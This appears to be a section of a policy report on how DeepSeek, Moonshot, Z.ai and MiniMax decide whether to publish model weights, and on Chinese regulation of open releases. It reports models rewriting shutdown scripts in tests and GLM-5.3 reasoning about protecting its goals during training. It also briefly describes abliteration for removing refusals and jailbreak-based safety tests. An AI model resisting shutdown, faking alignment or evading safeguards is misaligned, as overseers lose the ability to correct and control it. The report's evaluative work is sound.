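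DeepSeek's account of risk has changed more. The company used to describe AI technology as neutral. Now it cites growing research suggesting that the most advanced general-purpose models could cause harm across society, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that DeepSeek attributes this risk to a model's abilities and inclinations, the resources it can reach, and the setting in which it runs. Because the risk depends partly on a model's abilities, DeepSeek has a reason to treat a very capable model differently from a weak one.

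### Separate approval for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek will decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so approval for the website and API doesn't automatically cover the download (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes this as two approvals). Before either, it tests the model in four domains:

- Cyberattack covers the ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
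- Chemical and biological risk covers making it easier to design, develop, acquire, release or spread such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation covers persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying decision-makers whose choices have major effects.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-copying, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and building other AI systems autonomously.

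In each domain, DeepSeek asks, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level.

The third question is the most likely to produce different answers for hosting a model and releasing its weights. DeepSeek could reasonably decide that filters and account bans make it acceptable to host a model that can write working malware, but decline to release the weights because it can't count on those safeguards after a download.

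DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to. The distinction is useful to a company running an agent in its office, because an agent that rarely deceives is safer to use. But an attacker can retrain an open-weight model to change its tendencies, so a low tendency to deceive is weak evidence that the model is safe from deliberate misuse.

DeepSeek requires every model intended for open release to go through the tests with service-level safeguards switched off. It tested R1 in a similar way, but published the results eight months after the weights. The new policy requires testing before the decision to release, which is a major improvement.

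None of the published accounts of the policy mentions hostile retraining. If DeepSeek tests only the unaltered model, it could underestimate what the model can do after a skilled user retrains it, and put the model in too low a tier.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns a model a tier in each domain by comparing it with two groups of reference models: open-weight models that anyone can download, and the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. Overall benchmark rankings don't determine the tier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This prevents a mediocre average from hiding a dangerous strength in one domain.

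| Tier | Position within the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the hosted frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, applies strict safeguards, completes the safeguard-free test and considers a staged release; the ethics committee approves |
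| L3 | At or above the hosted frontier | The red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; the ethics committee approves |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. The company bases its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It considers where the model would run, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. The safety margin is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards.

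DeepSeek can publish an L2 model after meeting a list of conditions. It withholds L3 models by default, and can publish one only if its analysis gives a positive reason to believe that the remaining risk is well below the red line.

For L2 models, DeepSeek also gives priority to safeguards that still work after publication. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek describes several kinds of protection: filtering and cleaning the training data, training the model to behave safely, and placing guardrails around its hosted service. For a published model, this priority should mean data filtering above all, but the published accounts don't specify what hazardous material DeepSeek will filter out.

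DeepSeek must also estimate the severity and likelihood of each harm it identifies, and record how uncertain the estimate is and why. It must estimate how much the release would add to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative estimate is sensible, but DeepSeek isn't known to have set a cumulative level of risk at which it would stop, so the estimate may have no effect on a release.

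DeepSeek says it won't go ahead with a release at any tier if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It could then pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### The ethics committee

DeepSeek also disclosed that it has set up an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary.

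The committee's main power is to approve or block the release of an L2 or L3 model's weights. It also oversees the policy, considers major revisions, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be organisationally independent of the teams that release them, as ChinaTechNews reports.

This is much better than leaving the decision to whoever is in charge of a launch. *DeepSeek设伦理委员会管开源，真能管住AI的安全风险吗？* (硬件档案馆, 2026) argues that bringing the teams together should produce more balanced decisions, because model developers want to release quickly, safety staff want to minimise risk and lawyers worry about compliance. That seems right, but all these people work for DeepSeek, and most of the teams have priorities other than safety. If each of the seven teams sent one member, the safety team would have one seat in seven. The published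 accounts don't explain how the committee votes, whether the safety team can block a release, or whether management can overrule the committee.

### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model, Model X, and wants to publish its weights. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean greater ability on dangerous tasks. In practice, DeepSeek would use several tests and expert judgement in each domain, so the result would rarely be this clear.

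| Domain | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | Model X | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 60 | 40 | L1 |
| Cyberattack | 58 | 80 | 63 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 64 | 66 | L3 |

DeepSeek first runs the tests in all four domains with its filters off. The results for chemical and biological risk and for manipulation don't trigger a red-line analysis, but DeepSeek still has to complete its ordinary assessment in both domains and could stop the release if it found an unacceptable risk in either.

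The cyber result makes the process stricter. DeepSeek must analyse how close Model X comes to the relevant red line and apply safeguards that will remain in the downloaded copy. For example, it might retrain the model without some of the material on attack techniques. It must also consider releasing in stages, perhaps by hosting Model X first and looking for misuse.

Loss of control is the hardest part to assess. Suppose Model X can find and disable a shutdown script but usually fails to copy itself to another computer. DeepSeek might conclude that the model is below the red line by a sufficient margin because people could still switch off the machine. It would have to record that reasoning internally. If it couldn't establish the margin, it would have to keep the weights private, however good the cyber results were.

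The ethics committee must approve publication. Its members would need to see the test results in every domain, the five recorded estimates for each harm, both red-line analyses and the evidence for the safety margin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the L3 documentation as traceable written records, so someone should later be able to check what the committee relied on.

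DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate. These must cover basic facts about the model, its licence, intended uses, limitations and training data. They must also state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the domains the assessment covered, summarise DeepSeek's own and any outside test results, and give its main conclusions and reasons for the release.

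The L3 result for loss of control in effect governs the whole release, because a developer can't publish a model's weights while holding back its loss-of-control abilities. ChinaTechNews also describes the strictest barrier as applying to models that reach the frontier in any domain. But the result doesn't put Model X at L3 in other domains. DeepSeek would still follow the L2 rules for cyberattacks and wouldn't need to establish an L3 margin for biology. It could also offer Model X as a hosted service under a separate approval.

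Separate tiers could miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can evade shutdown is more worrying if it can also break into other computers. A careful committee would ask for a joint analysis of the two risks, but no known rule requires it to.

### How the rules would have treated earlier models

DeepSeek hadn't announced any release decision under the policy by 5 December 2026. Comparisons with its earlier models give some idea of how the tiers might work, but none is a proper test.

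R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, when no other open model was known to be as good. If its dangerous abilities had been similar to its general ability, it would have been at least L2 in some domains and possibly L3. In that case, DeepSeek would have needed the safety tests it didn't publish until September.

V4.1 Flash, from October 2026, would probably have been rated L2 for cyberattacks. It had the highest cyber score among the open models in Mistral's comparison. Under the new rules, the committee would have had to approve the release of its weights.

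Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less dangerous than the best open models in every area tested, which suggests L1 in all of them, at least by November's standard. DeepSeek could therefore have published the model without a committee vote, even though the model often rewrote its shutdown script in Concordia's tests.

Behaviour like this could still matter in the ordinary L1 assessment, because DeepSeek asks about a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. It might even raise the model's tier. 刘 describes the tiers as comparing ability, while 程 describes L1 in terms of assessed risk, which could include how often a model misbehaves. DeepSeek should clarify whether misbehaviour can raise the tier, because a model that often resists shutdown ought to get a closer look even if its general abilities trail its rivals'.

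### Expert judgement and moving comparisons

The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. A benchmark score can become meaningless once most models do well on the test, and a precise number can measure the wrong thing, as xAI's honesty threshold did. Experts can also notice a problem that nobody built a benchmark for.

But outsiders can't easily check an expert's judgement, and DeepSeek isn't known to have named the models in its reference groups. METR's draft framework also leaves room for judgement, but it names three models and ties its biological tier to scores similar to theirs. A reader could apply that test to a new model and dispute the developer's result, but to do the same with DeepSeek's policy they would first have to guess which comparison the company made.

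DeepSeek's policy puts a model in the strictest tier, L3, if it matches a rival's hosted model. This is more cautious than a simple marginal-risk argument, under which a developer could claim that an ability is harmless to publish because a rival already offers it through an API. The rival's refusals may also lower its score on dangerous tasks, so DeepSeek's model could reach L3 sooner, which would be an error in the safer direction.

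The L1 rule could also lead to errors in the other direction. A model slightly weaker than the best open one can still add risk if it is much cheaper to run or refuses fewer harmful requests. The comparison point also rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger open model. If the best open model can already help someone make a biological weapon, a slightly worse model would still be L1 in that domain. METR's draft would rule out publishing either model's weights if it reached the draft's biological tier. DeepSeek's only relevant commitment would be its general promise not to accept an unacceptable risk.

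Özcan and colleagues argue that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. DeepSeek's L3 rule comes close to this because it requires the company to establish a margin before publishing. The company's L1 rule depends much more on what others have already released.

Another problem is that DeepSeek keeps the evidence for the margin in its internal records and doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could help attackers might itself help them. The required statement in the model card could be a good compromise if it names the reference models, gives the results and explains the decision. If it only says the remaining risk was acceptable, it will do little to help outsiders judge the committee's work.

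DeepSeek also promises that its licence and acceptable-use terms cover the harms identified in the policy, but the MIT licence, which it normally uses for weights, has no such terms. DeepSeek may mean the terms of its hosted service, or it may plan to add terms to future downloads.

After a release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems. If its safety measurements fall below expectations or fluctuate abnormally, it will investigate and may change its training data, training methods or detection tools. These steps can improve its service and the next model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

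### Reactions to the policy

观察者网 reported that many developers worried DeepSeek was preparing to stop publishing its models. BFM.ru's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск своих моделей с открытым исходным кодом* discussed how the decision would affect Russia, where developers often build on Chinese models. ChinaTechNews wrote that users outside China could end up with access to DeepSeek's best models only through an API, while running older or less risky ones locally.

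These concerns are legitimate, but the policy does not end open releases. Коммерсантъ's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* (2026), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg and Reuters, noted that DeepSeek won't necessarily withhold any new model. DeepSeek can still publish L1 models after an ordinary assessment, and even L3 models have a route to publication. CAISI found that V4 Pro was behind the American frontier in general ability. If DeepSeek's models stay that far behind in the four domains, the L3 rule will seldom apply.

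Others approved of the policy, including 硬件档案馆, which argued that it replaces an all-or-nothing choice with a graded decision and turns vague talk about safety into steps a company can carry out. This is the best case for the policy. Even with its gaps, it contains public promises that people can compare with what DeepSeek does.

The main doubt is whether DeepSeek will keep those promises when safety conflicts with its commercial interests. 刘 wrote that this remains to be seen for companies in such a competitive industry. 程 asked whether DeepSeek can keep up the safeguard-free tests and how it will quantify the safety margin. If DeepSeek publishes a model that scores L3 and would win many customers, its model card should show whether the margin was a real constraint.

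### Answers to the six questions, as of 5 December 2026

1. **Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?** Yes. DeepSeek assesses and approves the two separately.
2. **What capability would stop publication?** Reaching the hosted frontier in any of the four domains would stop it unless DeepSeek established and recorded a sufficient safety margin. In any tier, DeepSeek would also stop if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable. It isn't known to have set a fixed score for either decision.
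3. **Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?** DeepSeek now requires the first test before every open release. It isn't known to require the second.
4. **Against which reference models did the developer compare it?** DeepSeek will use the strongest open-weight models and the leading hosted models in each domain. It isn't known to have named them.
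5. **Who approves the release?** The ethics committee must approve publication of the weights for L2 and L3 models. For L1 models, DeepSeek hasn't publicly identified who gives the final approval.
6. **What does the developer publish about the decision?** DeepSeek promises a summary of the test results, its main conclusions and its reasons with each model. It doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin.

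## Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax: large open releases in 2026

DeepSeek assigns its tiers by comparing each new model with the strongest open one, which for much of 2026 came from Z.ai or Moonshot. A third company, MiniMax, announced a model of similar strength in December. None of the three is known to have adopted its own public rule for withholding weights, but Moonshot and MiniMax have begun to take precautions before releasing them.

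| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | Not compared here | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | About 2.8 trillion | Early November |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | By October 2026 | 428 billion | 23 October |
| M4 | MiniMax | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | Not public by 5 December |

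### Eleven days in July

When Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, it promised to publish the weights within eleven days, and it did. K3 is nearly three times the size of its 2025 predecessor, which had 1 trillion parameters according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot trained K3 to work with its weights rounded to about 4.25 bits each, which brings the download to about 1.5 TB:

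2.8 trillion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 trillion bytes

Within days of the announcement, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot benefit from hardware other companies had already bought. This benefit matters more to Chinese companies because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

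Commercial interests probably also explain the new licence. Moonshot had released K2 under a lightly modified MIT licence, which required only very large products to display the model's name. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the K3 licence still allows people to use, modify and share the model, but that certain companies that sell access to it must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above set thresholds for users or revenue must carry Moonshot's branding. A company that uses K3 only internally is exempt from both conditions. Moonshot doesn't appear to have explained the change, but it needed other companies to host K3 and presumably wanted a share of what they earned. These conditions wouldn't hinder an attacker, whose use would count as internal under the licence.

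Moonshot disclosed very little about the dangers of Kimi K3 when it published the weights. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports scores on 45 benchmarks, none of which tests for dangerous capabilities, and has no section on safety. Moonshot also published a technical report, but the card is what most downloaders will read. Moonshot's in-house coding test includes some cybersecurity tasks, so a footnote reports refusals. Of the test's 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot gave these figures to explain its rivals' scores and gave none for K3.

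### What the British and American governments found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at such tasks, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on average for 20 of the 41 flaws.

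The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

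One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker can try more than once, and if the true rate were 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

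The institutes emphasised that K3 was well behind the American frontier. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more important for a decision about publishing weights. K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, so it raised the level of hacking ability that anyone could download. The institutes also tested the American models with their server-side filters off, a form the public can't use, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Under the policy DeepSeek published five months later, K3 would probably have been an L2 model for cyberattacks and would have needed a committee's approval.

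It isn't known whether these results affected Moonshot's decision. The company had set its deadline before the results were public, as Mistral later did with Large 4, and eleven days was too short for a thorough outside assessment. AISI planned to test K3 more fully once the weights were available. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI's earlier tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had shown open models catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks during 2026.

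K3 matched leading American models on many ordinary coding tests but was weak at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers. Those answers would contain few examples of exploit-building, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This is speculative, but if it's right, the safeguards on closed models also held back the open models trained on their answers. The effect didn't last long, as Moonshot's next model showed.

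### Moonshot limits its next model's hacking skills

Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top. While preparing it, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models could do (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

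| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this frank account unusual for a model launch. It's also the closest any of the three companies has come to a release criterion, because Moonshot identified a dangerous ability, measured it and compared the result with a named open model. K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest of the four without the cuts, which brought it slightly below a model that anyone could already download.

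The limit is weak, though. The released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier, and the limit moves with rivals' releases, as DeepSeek's L1 tier does. Moonshot may not have had DeepSeek's score when it decided on the cuts, because V4.1 Flash seems to have come out only about a week before K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro from the finished K3, so it could filter only the later training. K3.1 Pro presumably retains whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and a skilled team might recover the missing nine or ten points by retraining the model on exploit examples.

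Moonshot isn't known to have promised to do the same for future models or reported a similar comparison for biology. It released the weights in early November, as TechNode confirmed in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### How far hardware cost limits misuse

At 1.5 TB, K3 is too large for a home computer. The compatible hardware listed on its page is a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 processors. The server holds eight of them, with a little over 2 TB of fast memory in total. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who could run a small Qwen model at home can't run K3.

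The hardware requirement does much less to stop a criminal group, because an attacker can rent the hardware for as long as an attack takes. At an assumed $6 per processor per hour, eight processors would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day, which governments and well-funded gangs could easily afford. The rental company would have a payment record and could close the account, but it wouldn't normally see what the customer asked the model to do.

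Most people don't need to rent a server, because hosting companies run the model and charge for each token. NVIDIA, for example, offers K3 on its own servers (NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026)). AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated network. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, a model of nearly the same size, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). At that price, 100 million tokens would cost at most $310, because input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. Kimi models cost more, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

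A hosting company can filter requests and ban users, which could restore some of the protection that an open release removes, but it may choose not to. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with K3's official weights running at another company without a filter. That is the right comparison for an open release, but the model's step-by-step reasoning was on only in the first setup, so either the filter or the reasoning setting could explain a difference in the results. The audit shows that people could get K3 without Moonshot's filter two weeks after the release, without buying any hardware. Moonshot could use its agreements with large hosts to require filters, though it isn't known to have done so.

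Removing K3's refusals also takes less computing power than the model's size suggests. One technique, abliteration, involves finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it, which takes far less computation than training.

Smaller models weaken the limit further. If someone distilled K3 into a small model, as DeepSeek did with R1, the result might run on a single graphics card. It probably wouldn't keep K3's ability to carry out a long attack unaided, but it could still learn to answer dangerous questions. Companies also keep improving their own smaller models. In October, MiniMax openly released M3.1 Flash (TechNode, *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model*, 2026), which has less than a sixth of K3's parameters.

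Hardware cost therefore limits how many people can run a very large model privately, and it gives defenders some time before similar abilities reach cheaper machines. That helps, but it's a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, because the protection shrinks every year and the weights stay public.

### Z.ai's GLM-5 series

In January 2026, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, became the first big Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. It released GLM-5 under the permissive MIT licence. It also co-wrote the Concordia AI framework, which recommends stricter thresholds for open models. But when it released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

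CAISI filled some of these gaps three weeks later by running the downloaded weights, as it had with DeepSeek's models. It found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Attackers could therefore get that level of ability without Anthropic's monitoring about four months after Opus 4.6 came out.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the tester framed a request. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, in which the model builds a working attack over many steps with no stated malicious purpose. The second result is more worrying because a sensible attacker wouldn't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the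 American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

Some of CAISI's results favoured Z.ai, which makes it harder to dismiss the assessment as an attack on a foreign competitor. For example, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI left the model's refusals in place throughout, so its safeguard results show how easily someone can misuse the model with prompts alone.

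In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a later model, occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its behaviour during training will shape future models. In these cases it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals.

Researchers could make a finding like this without the weights if a hosted service returned the model's full written reasoning. However, many closed services show only a summary, and a company can change or withdraw a hosted model before anyone repeats the study. With the weights, other researchers can rerun the same model, examine its internal activity while it reasons this way, or train it further to see whether the reasoning affects what it learns. Open weights clearly benefit safety here, although approved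 researchers could do the same work with restricted access to them.

### MiniMax M4 launched without its weights

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026 only as a hosted model. 박 (2026), in *MiniMax M4 출시*, found that the model's public repository contained a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, but no weights, licence or release date. On 5 December, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page still classed the model as proprietary and listed MiniMax as the only provider. Descriptions of M4 as open are therefore premature.

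MiniMax plans to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks (TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026)). This is a better order than Moonshot followed with K3, because MiniMax hasn't committed to a date. But MiniMax isn't known to have named the outside evaluators or said what result would make it withhold the weights. Without those details, the evaluations could be a formality before a release it has already decided on.

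The evaluations matter because M4 is strong. It tied with K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's general index, and in MiniMax's own comparison it led the open models on 27 of 30 benchmarks. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* that M4 showed such dangerous hacking abilities in testing that MiniMax restricted some of them before the launch. The downloadable version will keep these restrictions only if MiniMax built them into the model itself, as Moonshot did, rather than adding filters on its servers. The outside evaluators should test the exact version MiniMax plans to publish, with any server filters off.

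### Answers to the six questions

1. **Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?** Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro does in part, because it links the cuts in training data to the open release. MiniMax plans evaluations before publishing M4's weights, although it already hosts the model. Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI makes the distinction, but Z.ai isn't known to have turned it into a release rule for GLM models.
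2. **What capability would stop publication?** None of the three is known to have named one. Moonshot's aim of not going beyond other open models in cyberattacks comes closest, and it led Moonshot to change the model, not to withhold it.
3. **Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?** CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, and Agarwal tested K3 without Moonshot's filter, both after release. No results after hostile retraining are known for any of the three companies' 2026 models.
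4. **Against which reference models did the developer compare it?** Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with that of K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The published comparisons for K3, GLM-5.2 and M4 were mainly about useful abilities.
5. **Who approves the release?** None of the companies has publicly identified a person or committee.
6. **What does the developer publish about the decision?** Moonshot published the results of its exploit test and its reason for the cuts with K3.1 Pro, but nothing comparable on K3's model card. Z.ai left the safety results for GLM-5.2 to outsiders. MiniMax has announced that it will evaluate M4 first, and hasn't committed publicly to releasing the findings.

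## What Chinese rules and shared frameworks ask of open releases

Five of the developers covered here are Chinese, and of these only DeepSeek is known to have its own rule for withholding weights. Chinese law could impose one, but so far it has mainly regulated services that companies run for the public in China. An export proposal from October 2026 would cover the weights themselves, but it would automatically permit most open releases.

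### The 2023 measures apply to public services

China's main regulation for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Uploading weights for others to download therefore does not, by itself, fall under the measures.

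A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulators. In practice this includes general-purpose chatbots, so a company like DeepSeek has to file for its own app. A technical document from February 2024 explains the assessment and lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Under the same document, companies should also watch for models that could help make malware or biological weapons, or that could copy themselves, but there is no pass mark for these dangers.

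A company can meet the refusal targets partly by running a filter on its servers, so a filing shows little about how the same model behaves once someone downloads it. Whoever runs the service must also comply, so a Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on someone else's open model must satisfy the regulators itself, while a user in Brazil does not have to.

The rules do affect the weights. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out that Chinese models have some political discipline built in at release (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Part of the safety training in a downloaded model is therefore political censorship, which does nothing to hinder a cyberattack.

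### A national framework without a test for release

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee helped produce in September 2025, covers more severe risks, including misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of AI. On open models, it warns that a flaw in a widely used foundation model can spread to the products built on it, and that open release can make it easier for criminals to train harmful models.

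These are the right worries, but the framework is guidance, not law. It sets no capability level above which a developer should keep weights private, so a company could agree with all of it and still publish the weights of any model.

### Voluntary promises and red lines

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the government, organised a set of safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks.

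The commitments set no conditions for publishing weights, and even the promise of transparency seems to have had little effect on the signatories' later releases. DeepSeek released R1 a month after signing, and Alibaba released Qwen3 three months after that, both without safety results.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is much closer to something a developer could use. Concordia AI wrote it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and they released the first version in July 2025. Below each red line it sets a yellow line, an early warning that a model is getting close. Together the lines divide models into three zones:

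| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

To classify a model, the developer considers the same three factors as DeepSeek's policy: the setting, the source of the harm and the model's abilities. The developer of a hosted model can influence all three, for example by refusing accounts to suspicious customers. Once the weights are public, the classification depends almost entirely on the model's abilities.

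The yellow zone's "controlled deployment" is hard to reconcile with a public download. Read strictly, the framework seems to rule out publishing a yellow-zone model unless safeguards inside the weights can bring it back to green, which would be a demanding rule. When the Shanghai laboratory applied the framework to recent models in 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. It also couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Many of the strongest models of the time were already free to download.

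Concordia AI's later framework with Z.ai addresses open release directly, but neither framework is binding. The red lines can affect a release only if a developer adopts them, as DeepSeek did in its December policy.

### The October export proposal

China controls technology exports through the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM)'s *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which has one list of technologies that may not leave the country and a longer list of those that need permission. In mid-2026 the ministry began closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about adding advanced AI models to the catalogue. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export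 restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the restrictions might cover open-weight models.

On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the thresholds from the draft's annex. A large model would be restricted if any one of these were true:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
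- it had at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranked in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, MiniMax M4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max all pass the second threshold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, doesn't, but it could still be covered if it ranks high enough.

The draft would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", which Chinese law defines as data bearing on national security and other vital state interests, and restrict those trained on less sensitive "important data". The state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that these rules would apply regardless of size.

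What happens to a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation:

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls on model exports |
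| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Within the controls, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Within the controls, with an automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Needs a licence |

The draft therefore treats publishing weights separately from hosting, unlike most of the developers' own documents. The ministry says it is concerned about restricted technology being transferred out of China. That happens when a foreigner downloads the weights, but not when they send questions to a server in Hangzhou. An automatic licence removes most of the practical difference between the two, since the ministry says companies could in effect export as soon as they file.

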